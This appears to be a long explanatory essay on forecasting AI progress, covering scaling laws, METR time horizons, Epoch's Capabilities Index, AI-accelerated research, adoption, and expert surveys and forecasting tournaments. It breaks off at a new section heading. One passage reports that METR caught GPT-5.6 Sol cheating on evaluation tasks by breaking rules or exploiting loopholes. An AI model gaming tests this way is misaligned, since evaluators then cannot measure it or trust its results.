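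With such a curve, a developer can train a few small, cheap models and estimate the average error of a much larger one before paying for it. But the curve doesn't show which abilities the larger model will have, and those abilities are what customers pay for. Chemistry problems make up a tiny share of all text, so a model could become far better at chemistry while its average error hardly changed.

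Abilities can also appear suddenly while a model's average error falls smoothly. Suppose a calculation takes twenty steps and a single slip ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes correctly 82% of the time. Someone who tests only the final answers will see a useless model followed by a useful one. To predict when the change will happen, a forecaster would need to know how accuracy on this kind of step depends on average error, and scaling laws do not describe that relationship.

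Hobbs and colleagues also stress that scaling laws describe past models and are not "immutable rules". Researchers disagree about what the models learn. If they mostly memorise examples and fill in the gaps between them, more of the same training may eventually stop improving them. Studies of the models' inner workings have found that the models form abstract concepts and reuse them, which is evidence against this view. But they still reason less reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

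The main source of progress changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first of its *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers train these models partly by *reinforcement learning*, setting problems whose answers they can check and rewarding the model for reasoning that reaches the right answer. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's improvements had come largely without larger training runs. Leading systems had gone from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over a hundred fields. A forecaster who understood scaling laws perfectly in the summer of 2024 would still have missed these improvements, because a curve for next-word error is little help in predicting how much a model gains from reinforcement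 learning.

### Tests that models outgrow

Even if training curves can't tell us what a model will be able to do, we can test the model once it exists, usually with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Once models answer nearly everything correctly, scores can't rise much further, a problem called *saturation*. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI capability is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it, with a gain of 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that benchmarks are a poor basis for forecasting because the tests that will challenge future models don't exist yet.

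The nonprofit METR found a way round the problem by measuring each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It collects tasks in software and research, some of which take people seconds and others most of a day or longer, and runs each model on them. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

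where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *b* sets how steeply success falls off. The model's *time horizon* is *h*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The method puts a model from 2019 and a model from 2026 on the same scale, and the horizon has grown roughly exponentially between them. How fast it has grown depends on where one starts counting. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and published these doubling times:

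| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows seventeenfold. Forecasters who extend these trends to a given date can therefore get very different answers from the same measurements. The newest trend may be the best guide because methods changed in 2024, or it may be a temporary speed-up.

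The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set better overall.

The measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, where forecasters most need them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR can find where a model starts to fail only if it has enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had too few. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The apparent acceleration that winter might have been real or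 a statistical accident.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in the summer, raised a different problem. METR (2026) caught it cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole in it, more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes as "nearly seven full-time human work weeks". Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

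None of the three ways to score attempts in which a model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks, which were already scarce. METR did not consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published, so readers could learn about this problem only with the developer's permission.

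### Why an average can rise steadily

Another measure of progress has worked much better. Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 because models were nearing the top scores on individual benchmarks. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Epoch uses models tested on the same benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is, and then ranks all the models, much as a teacher could rank pupils who sat different exams if a few had sat both.

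Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year. Some of the models that set a new high were:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | none (fixed point) |
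| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The record score on the index rose by about 13 points in the eleven months before GPT-5 and about 12 in the ten months after it. Hobbs and colleagues had expected growth in computing for reasoning training to slow by 2026, because such training would by then be using nearly all the computing that developers had for training. If that growth did slow, the effect is not visible in the index.

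Progress looks regular on one measure even though METR cannot say whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270. Averaging partly explains the difference. A model may do unusually well on one benchmark and badly on another, and these deviations partly cancel over many benchmarks. METR's estimate for a strong model depends on a handful of long tasks, so a few unusual results can change it substantially.

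The same difference can also look small on the index and large in hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to a doubling of the horizon at 80% success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, well inside METR's range. An error of three points is small on a scale that has passed 160, but it changes the horizon by a factor of about one and a half in either direction. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose horizon METR could not measure, had an ordinary score of 161.1 on the index, just below Claude Fable 5.

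The steady trend is still useful to forecasters because it suggests that overall progress does not jump with each new model. But it covers only about two years, and it began with a speed-up that extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 in June 2024 to 142 two years later, but it reached 162. The intervals in the table are also getting wider, and the one for Claude Fable 5 spans more than five months of progress at the current rate.

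The units of Epoch's index have no meaning outside it. Globaia explains that Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. Epoch also refits the whole index when it adds models or benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points. A forecaster may be fairly confident that the best model will gain another 14 points next year and still not know whether it will be able to run a company's payroll.

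### From test scores to useful work

Lee observes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, and that much real work is none of these. In a test, a model may have to repair a fault in a program, but an employee who gets a customer complaint has to find out whether there is a fault, ask the colleague who wrote that part of the program, and perhaps persuade the customer that it works as intended.

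In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam uses them to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task length he projects from the index is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the projections from June to October, so the gap was widening.

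Some of that gap was predictable. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code might work up to ten times faster, which would leave a three- or fourfold gap to explain. Naam's argument is strongest against the assumption that an AI system with a time horizon of many hours can be left alone with a day's work. It is weaker as a measure of how fast the systems are improving. If researchers give better models vaguer and more difficult jobs, the success rate on tasks of a given length may stay flat even as the models improve.

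Controlled trials of earlier tools also gave mixed results. Hobbs and colleagues describe trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company in which developers with AI assistants completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. In another trial, experienced developers working in their own areas of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. Researchers have not settled why the results differ, but the second result is a reason to be wary of workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

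### AI that speeds up AI research

AI could speed up AI research itself. If a model helps researchers build a better model, that one may help even more with the next. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how each gain compares with the last. Suppose one model speeds research up by 10% of its original pace, its successor adds another 5%, and the next adds 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total never exceeds 20%. If each gain is larger than the one before, the process sustains itself and accelerates until some other resource runs short. In the extreme case, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build their successors without people.

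The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which gave METR eleven weeks of access to confidential research, staff and unreleased models. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports the results, which METR published on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in the coming year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, so its development still depended on people.

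The estimated acceleration in scores is uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, and METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

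Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model gave METR a much larger estimate, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that is even roughly right, most of the extra productivity is not turning into better models. That could happen if experiments take as long to run as before and everyone is waiting for the same computers. Or the staff may be overestimating, as the developers in the trial did.

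Naam acknowledges METR's finding but doubts that AI explains so much of the acceleration. He points out that Anthropic was coming from behind, and that catching up with competitors is easier than leading them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they don't establish how much AI contributed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in effect replies, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone who plots only public models can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from a single jump, but that the acceleration is clear once internal models are added. The steady line on Epoch's index is based on released models, so it could stay straight for some time after progress inside a company had sped up.

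Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration. That makes it less likely that the team found one because they were looking for one, though it doesn't help anyone check the parts of the report that Anthropic removed.

An earlier METR experiment had less dramatic results. Volunteers in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work, which it valued at about $2,500. It then gave six AI models the same task with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no real progress. AI was better value than human work only for small budgets, up to about $3,300 at best. The contest's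 organiser thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable but found many of them unoriginal. However, METR tested public models working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers were working alongside stronger ones.

Both results fit a loop that already speeds up research but still needs people. A forecaster can't tell from them whether the next gain will be larger or smaller than the last. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, and if it succeeds, the past pace of progress will be a poor guide to what follows. If researchers' wait for computers turns out to be the real limit, progress could instead surge and then level off.

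### Which abilities come next

Even a forecaster who got the overall pace right could be wrong about what AI will be good at. In 2013, as Second Thoughts points out, someone could have extended the charted trend in speech recognition by two years and done reasonably well, but they could not have predicted from the same chart that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

Current models improve fastest at tasks where developers can check the answers automatically, such as mathematics and tightly specified programming, because reinforcement learning works best there. Hobbs and colleagues report that gains from this training seem to carry over to other subjects less than gains from training on text did. At the time of their review, models were still weak at learning from experience after training, noticing their own mistakes and reasoning in languages with little written material. A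 company could therefore have a system that solves competition mathematics but has to be told the same client's preferences every week.

The pattern doesn't hold reliably enough to forecast from. The same review, which used evidence up to October 2025, projected that physical skills would keep improving more slowly than purely mental ones if trends continued, though it allowed for a breakthrough. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that it scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Its score on a programming benchmark rose less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. Robot tasks are much easier in a simulated kitchen than in a real one, and a single benchmark doesn't make a trend, but the larger gain came in an area where forecasters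 had reason to expect slow progress.

The order in which AI gains abilities can matter more than its average ability, because two systems with the same index score could have very different effects on the labour market. The futures that Hobbs and colleagues consider include one in which AI does most digital work but cannot control robots well, and another in which it is highly capable but forgets what it learns. The first would threaten accountants' jobs before plumbers'. In the second, an employer might keep experienced staff mainly because they remember what happened last year.

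### How quickly society adopts it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that even impressive AI will take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products and organisations adapting to them. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little to change a hospital's liability, a bank's old computers or a profession's rules. Institutions also have good reason to move slowly where errors can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects because answering bar exam questions, for example, differs from the work lawyers do.

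Their essay cites a survey that shows how a high adoption figure can mislead. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Companies have also remained hesitant as AI has become more capable. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper edge of METR's range in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that such a record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

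Programming has moved much faster. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 29% of the Python code American programmers produced in December 2024. By late 2026, AI was writing more than 90% of all code at Anthropic. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers can test code at once and easily undo mistakes. But it does show that adoption won't take "decades" in every occupation. AI may also make its own adoption easier, by rewriting a bank's old software or learning to use the bank's existing systems.

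The more serious problem for their argument is that AI can have some effects without being widely adopted. The companies that build AI can use a new model the day they finish training it, without having to persuade customers and often without needing a regulator's approval. If AI research can accelerate itself, most of the acceleration could happen inside a few firms while hospitals are still running pilot projects. A criminal can also use AI to break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital hasn't adopted it. The AI agents that got into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, before anyone had bought them.

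Governments and companies may also decide to slow development, as some companies briefly did in 2026, and a trend line can't include a decision that nobody has made yet. Even without such decisions, Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect gradual change in most workplaces. Those reasons are much weaker for cyberattacks and for AI research itself, so a forecaster can consistently expect slow change in employment and fast change in those two areas.

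## Surveys of AI researchers

When trends can't settle these questions, forecasters can ask the people who build the systems. The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which has been run four times and is led by Katja Grace at the research project AI Impacts. People who cite it usually give a single year, such as 2047, although no respondent may have named that year. Respondents each give a few numbers, which the organisers turn into curves and then combine into one forecast. Some of the organisers' choices in doing this can move the result by decades.

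### From three answers to a curve

The organisers list everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, rather than picking experts by reputation, and write to each author they can reach. In 2022 they used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added three conferences and a journal, which brought the list to about 20,000 people. The invitation describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offers payment, which is $50 according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

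The best-known question is about HLMI, the point at which unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Any task that machines cannot do, such as wiring a house, therefore delays HLMI, but a hospital's refusal to use the machines does not.

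To produce the three pairs of a year and a probability, half of the respondents receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half receive periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and fill in the probabilities. Three points leave most of the curve blank, so the organisers complete it with a *gamma distribution*, a family of lopsided curves that start at the present and tail off into the future. The chance of arrival around *t* years from now is proportional to

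*t*^(*k* − 1) *e*^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it over a longer or shorter time. For each respondent, a computer finds the *k* and *θ* that bring the cumulative curve closest to the three answers, by minimising the sum of the squared gaps in probability. Two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but rarely three, so the fitted curve is usually a compromise.

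Finally, the organisers average the respondents' cumulative probabilities for each year. In the 2023 survey, that average reached 50% in 2047.

### Two respondents, one average

Suppose only two people, Anna and Boris, answer the survey at the end of 2023. Anna's fitted curve reaches 10% in 2027, 50% at the end of 2030 and 90% in 2036. Boris's curve reaches 10% in 2062, 50% at the end of 2080 and 90% in 2105.

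| By the end of | Anna | Boris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 2040 | 98% | 0% | 49% |
| 2050 | 100% | 1% | 51% |
| 2060 | 100% | 8% | 54% |
| 2080 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2100 | 100% | 86% | 93% |

The average curve reaches 10% in 2028 and 90% in 2096, so its 80% interval is 68 years wide, compared with 9 years for Anna's and 43 for Boris's. Its median is 2046, but Anna and Boris each give about a one-in-a-thousand chance that HLMI will arrive in that year. Anna is almost certain that it will have arrived long before then, and Boris is almost certain that it will take much longer.

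The average is still a reasonable belief for a reader who trusts Anna and Boris equally and knows nothing else. It then expresses the reader's uncertainty about which of them is right. But reporting that "researchers expect HLMI in 2046" would be a mistake, since neither Anna nor Boris expects it then.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the individual answers from the 2023 survey. One large group of respondents thought it nearly impossible that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, while another thought it nearly certain. Answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were less polarised but still varied widely.

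A casual reader can miss this disagreement in the published chart. The narrow band around the average measures only how precisely the organisers know the average, but it looks like a range of opinion. The band narrowed in 2023 because more people answered, and Grace and colleagues warn that respondents' views had not converged. Adamczewski shows that a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

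### Four editions

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The longer invitation list does not explain the jump, because respondents from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the rest. There was little sign of movement before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that put human-level machine intelligence at 2060. It also reports that the combined date from a small group who had answered in 2016 moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people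 the shift could easily be chance.

The survey also asks about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and these answers are hard to reconcile with the headline forecast in a single view of AI progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had moved later. So researchers brought forward the date at which they expected machines to be able to do everything, but pushed back the dates for most of the tasks the survey had asked about longest.

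AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Respondents had answered about 21 months earlier, in the month that OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models. So they had seen very little of the method behind much of the progress since. The date of 2042 is best read as the opinion of researchers when that progress was beginning.

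In an October 2026 Cybernews poll reported by Playtech, two thirds of the 103 researchers thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. This result is not directly comparable with forecasts of HLMI. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is a far easier standard because it leaves out physical work and does not require machines to be better or cheaper than human workers. More than half of the researchers also thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

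### How the wording moves the date

Respondents give much earlier forecasts when they are asked for the year that matches a given probability than when they are asked for the probability by a given year. In the 2023 survey, the group asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2040, 17 years away, while the group asked for probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The organisers assign the versions of the question at random, so the two groups should hold the same opinions.

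The raw answers Adamczewski tabulates show the same thing without fitted curves. When the question was how long it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, the median answer was 20 years. When the question was how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that people asked to name the year when an event will have a 10% chance of having happened must suppose that it will happen eventually, whereas people asked for a probability can answer zero. Many did answer zero when asked about the automation of all occupations, and the median answer for the next ten years was 0%.

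Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecast most, from 2047 to 2116 in the 2023 survey. The occupations question is about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

The two questions also differ in that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers will be automated, and then have to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well lead them to give a later date. The missing assumption could also add some years, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain a 69-year gap.

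Grace and colleagues also made a third estimate. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, and extrapolated from the answers. The median result was 19 years. The survey's estimates therefore place something like human-level AI 19, 24 or 93 years away, depending on the question.

### Other ways to fit and average

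Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data with different choices at each step. The rows below give the years in which each version of the forecast reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance.

| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, his method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the occupations question comes out six years earlier than the published 2116.)

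He first replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. About 15% of the original fits were extremely poor because they were based on squared gaps, which count a difference of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changed the odds from nine to one to thousands to one. Correcting these fits hardly changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the others were acceptable.

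The method of averaging matters much more. Suppose nine people give an event a 1% chance by some year and a tenth person gives it 90%. The mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. The original method takes the mean, so a few confident people can raise the early part of the curve and a few confident sceptics can lower the late part. Adamczewski takes the median at each year, which gives a more concentrated forecast. He rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low".

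Other methods of combining the answers have worse problems. Averaging the number of years fails because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years. Averaging the odds geometrically would give extreme scepticism more weight than the ordinary mean does. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the sceptic says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric result falls to 1%. But a single answer of 0% can make the geometric result zero, and many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%.

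He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each, and this choice affected the result most. When he kept the two questions apart, his methods gave nearly the same medians as the original methods, so pooling accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. He argues that publishing two dates lets readers choose the one they like. Of the seven academic works he found that reported either result, six gave only the earlier HLMI date and one gave both dates.

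One could object that if respondents understood the questions differently, the pooled date describes no event that anyone had in mind. Adamczewski replies that the original forecast already pools answers to two ways of asking for a date, which also disagree. That is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the published date of 2047, but a reader could equally conclude that neither pair of answers should be pooled. His advice to report at least two points on the curve, along with the spread of opinion around them, is easier to accept. For 2048, the pooled forecast is 20%, but the middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60%.

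### Who answers

In 2023, 15% of the people invited took the survey. In December 2024 the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses and, as Portfolio reports, about 10% replied. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. If the people who didn't reply think differently from those who did, the results are skewed.

Earlier surveys were much more exposed to selection bias. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that 72 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey came from a single conference on artificial general intelligence, and that this group was the most likely to reply. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

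AI Impacts replies that its response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that the vague invitation and the payment are meant to attract people with no strong views on the subject. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit because the content annoyed them. Only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

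Much of this defence concerns the survey's question about human extinction, which has drawn most of the complaints. The comparison of different groups is more useful for judging the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for this would probably make the forecast date slightly earlier. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers, so their lower response rate can't change the overall result much. These comparisons cannot detect differences in opinion between people of the same sex and background who responded and those who did not.

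Even with more replies, the sample could still be biased. Sarma and colleagues point out that because everyone on the list has chosen to work on AI, it may over-represent people who are optimistic about its potential. The organisers also think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the newest edition, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. These staff know the most about unreleased models but also have the largest financial interest in rapid progress, so including more of them might not make the forecast more accurate.

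### Whether building AI helps in forecasting it

Researchers who have spent years training models know a good deal about what tends to go wrong, but they learn little from that work about electricity, investment, regulation and the price of robots, which also affect the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other subjects have often forecast poorly.

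One of the survey's results gives some reason to doubt respondents' forecasts even on technical questions. In 2023 they expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems. Mathematics has since been one of the areas where models improved fastest. The predicted order may still prove correct, but it was a poor guide to where progress would come first.

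Defenders of such surveys usually argue that a crowd can be accurate even when its members are not, because their errors cancel. Grace and colleagues cite this argument but also see why it may fail here. Errors cancel when some people guess too early and others too late for unrelated reasons. The wording of a question shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, and surveying more people would not reduce that shift. If two random halves of the same group give estimates of 17 and 34 years, at least one half is far off as a group.

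AI Impacts argues that governments already act on guesses about when advanced AI will arrive, whether or not they write them down, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever happens to be making the decision. It recommends treating the survey results as rough estimates and studying the question more closely. The argument is persuasive when the alternative is an official's unexamined hunch, but less so when it is a forecaster who has answered many such questions and had the answers scored, since the researchers in this survey spend about 15 minutes on it and never learn how accurate their answers were.

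## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

The organisers of forecasting panels and prediction platforms write resolution criteria, forecasters revise their answers as news comes in, and the organisers score those answers once the outcome is clear. Someone who told a survey that AGI would exist by 2030 can still argue in 2031 that it did, but they would have much less room to argue if they had forecast that a single system would pass four specified tests by 2030.

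### How to score a forecast

The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose the event happens. A forecaster who had said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and one who had said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so on this question the first forecaster did much worse than a person with no opinion.

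One question isn't enough to show which forecaster is better, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. If each person repeats their forecast on ten such questions and the event happens in only one of them, the first person's average score is 0.09 and the second's is 0.34.

Forecasters also can't improve their expected Brier score by shading their answers. If someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, she expects to score

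*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*.

The *logarithmic score* is proper too. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which developers also use to measure a language model's error in predicting the next word. The two forecasters above score 2.30 and 0.51. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly the same Brier score (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecast of 0% scores infinity. This difference matters for AI because some forecasters consider outcomes likely that others consider nearly impossible.

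### A tournament of experts and superforecasters

Researchers call people who repeatedly earn excellent scores *superforecasters*. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his team found the first of them in tournaments on world politics that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. According to Longterm Wiki, the team beat the simple average of the crowd by picking out talented forecasters, training people, putting them in teams and giving some answers more weight than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which is hard to explain by luck. But they showed this skill on fairly short-term political questions.

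In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts mainly estimated the chances of human extinction and other catastrophes. They worked alone in the first stage, in separate teams of superforecasters or experts in the second, and in mixed teams in the third. In the fourth, they read another team's reasoning before settling their final answers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that cash prizes, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement on good predictions, but the two groups did not agree.

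Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Ideal reasoners who heard each other's best arguments would have changed their views more. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely about the distant future, where they did not risk an embarrassing score. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. That pattern would also appear if those people thought the danger was decades away.

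The tournament included two questions about the arrival of AGI, and Hadshar gives the results in an account written with the institute. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. The experts' figures were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Naming a judge lets the organisers score forecasts without defining AGI, but participants then have to forecast Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology. Someone else will also have to judge the forecasts for 2100.

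The other question required a single system to pass four tests. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who were trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 5% chance by 2035 and a 95% chance by 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a 5% chance by 2029 and a 95% chance by 2097.

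After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, with no reward for accuracy this time. The median superforecaster said 13%. The superforecasters who answered the earlier Bostrom question had given a 20.5% chance that he would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The two answers can be consistent because the later question defined AGI more strictly, as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or that transformed the world about as much. The superforecasters may also have expected Bostrom to declare AGI too soon.

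Participants made their last tournament forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Nobody has updated them, so the dates 2046 and 2060 are best treated as a record of what informed people thought then.

### A panel that answers again

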